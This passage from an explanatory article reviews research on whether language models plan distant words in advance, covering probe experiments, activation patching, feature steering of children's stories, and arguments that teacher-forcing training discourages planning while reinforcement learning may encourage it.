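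They also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an overall plan followed by a period of more local writing. A simpler explanation for the fall is that they trained the probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, and states from the middle of a sentence may encode the same information differently. The rise is unsurprising because the text contains more clues to the animal as the word approaches.

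Dong and colleagues do not settle whether the information they found influences the response. Hanna and Ameisen's patching experiment tested this for the story animals. Replacing everything at the last token of the prompt did not change the animal in more than 70% of cases. If that token had held the only record of the model's choice, the replacement should have changed the animal nearly every time.

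The experiment doesn't rule out a choice stored elsewhere, because the rest of the original prompt, including the first sentence of the story, was still in place. Hanna and Ameisen note that several positions might each hold part of a plan. But a model that improvised would also tend to write the same animal again, because it could still read the same opening sentence. Replacement was somewhat more effective in Llama-3 8B, the only model that both they and Dong and colleagues tested. None of the work discussed here includes a comparable test for the other five properties that the probes predict, so the claim about whole responses rests on what can be predicted from the prompt.

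### Steering stories towards a word

Models rarely seem to commit on their own to a distant word in ordinary prose, but researchers can insert a target and test whether a model can prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen did this with features from their couplet experiments, such as the one active before "in the night". They gave models the beginnings of sentences from simple children's stories and set the features to three, five or seven times their usual strength.

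For example, a model continued a story about a girl called Mia with "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" feature strengthened, it wrote "She saw a cat in the night". Strengthening a "dream" feature led to phrases such as "a recurring dream". In both cases, the model wrote words that lead up to the target word instead of writing it immediately.

Hanna and Ameisen counted a continuation as a full success if it contained the target word, made sense up to that word, and changed the earlier words in a way that suited the target. A program checked for the word, and Claude judged whether the text made sense. The researchers assessed the earlier words by hand because Claude's judgments of them were unreliable.

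Larger models were better at producing the target word and at adapting the text before it, but not at keeping the text coherent. Even in the best case, only about 10% of continuations met all three conditions. The result also depended on steering strength. When the steering was too strong, models put the target word where it didn't fit or wrote little else.

As in the couplets, the lookahead distance in "in the night" is only two tokens. The model may also have learned the whole phrase as a unit, in which case strengthening "night" would make "in the" more likely even if the model had no general method of preparing for a later word. "Recurring" is a less obvious choice before "dream", but "recurring dream" is also a familiar phrase. Hanna and Ameisen themselves suggest that the features may work by promoting stock phrases that end in the target.

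### Why training may discourage long commitments

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that teacher forcing, the usual form of training, can prevent a model from learning to plan. In teacher forcing, a model predicts each token after seeing the correct text up to that point, even if it would have written something else.

Their example is a network in which several arms lead out from a starting point, and one of them ends at a marked goal. The model has to write the path from the start to the goal. Only the first step is hard to choose, because after that each point has just one successor. To choose the right arm, the model should start at the goal and trace the path backwards.

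During training, the model can predict most of the path in an easier way. The correct first step is already in the text when the model predicts the second, so it only has to look up which point comes next. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat. Once the model has learned it, training on the later steps no longer helps it learn to trace the path from the goal. Only the first step still requires that, and the error on that one step does little to help the model find the method. When the model then has to write a path by itself, it has no good way to choose an arm. With five arms, a random choice would be right 20% of the time.

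*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) discusses a version of the training that hides the correct earlier steps. This version didn't work consistently, but its partial success supports the view that supplying those steps causes at least some of the problem.

The same could happen in prose, where the training text supplies the correct "an" or "is" whether or not the model predicted it. In a couplet, the poet has already written a line that leads to the rhyme, so the model gets practice at finishing well-prepared lines. Training still penalizes the model for each preparatory word it fails to predict, but that penalty may be small because many other words could have begun the line.

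A model could still learn to plan. People often write with a later word in mind, and a model that predicted their text perfectly would have to reproduce how that later word affects the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues' experiments also show that errors on later tokens can lead a model to store useful information early. But those errors change only the model's hidden states, because the words are fixed during training. The model gets no direct reward for choosing an earlier word that would make a later one fit better, so it has to learn such choices by imitation. This may help explain why, in the Qwen-3 models, forward planning improves with size before backward planning does.

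### Training on the model's own text

Reinforcement learning can remove this limitation. The model writes a complete text, which a program or judge then scores, and training makes the choices that led to a high score more likely. If an early word leads the model into a line it can't finish well, the score for the whole line falls, and the model becomes less likely to choose that word again. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may put more pressure on models to plan, but they didn't test this.

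The mixed differences between base and instruction-trained models don't settle the matter, because the instruction-trained models had also learned from different text.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on finished couplets and the other on scores for couplets it had written itself, with the same first lines and a similar amount of training. Researchers could then compare the copies in the regeneration test and see whether replacing the hidden state at the line break changes the second line. The score should depend on whether the line makes sense as well as whether it rhymes, because a model rewarded only for rhyme could improvise a line and force a rhyme at the end.
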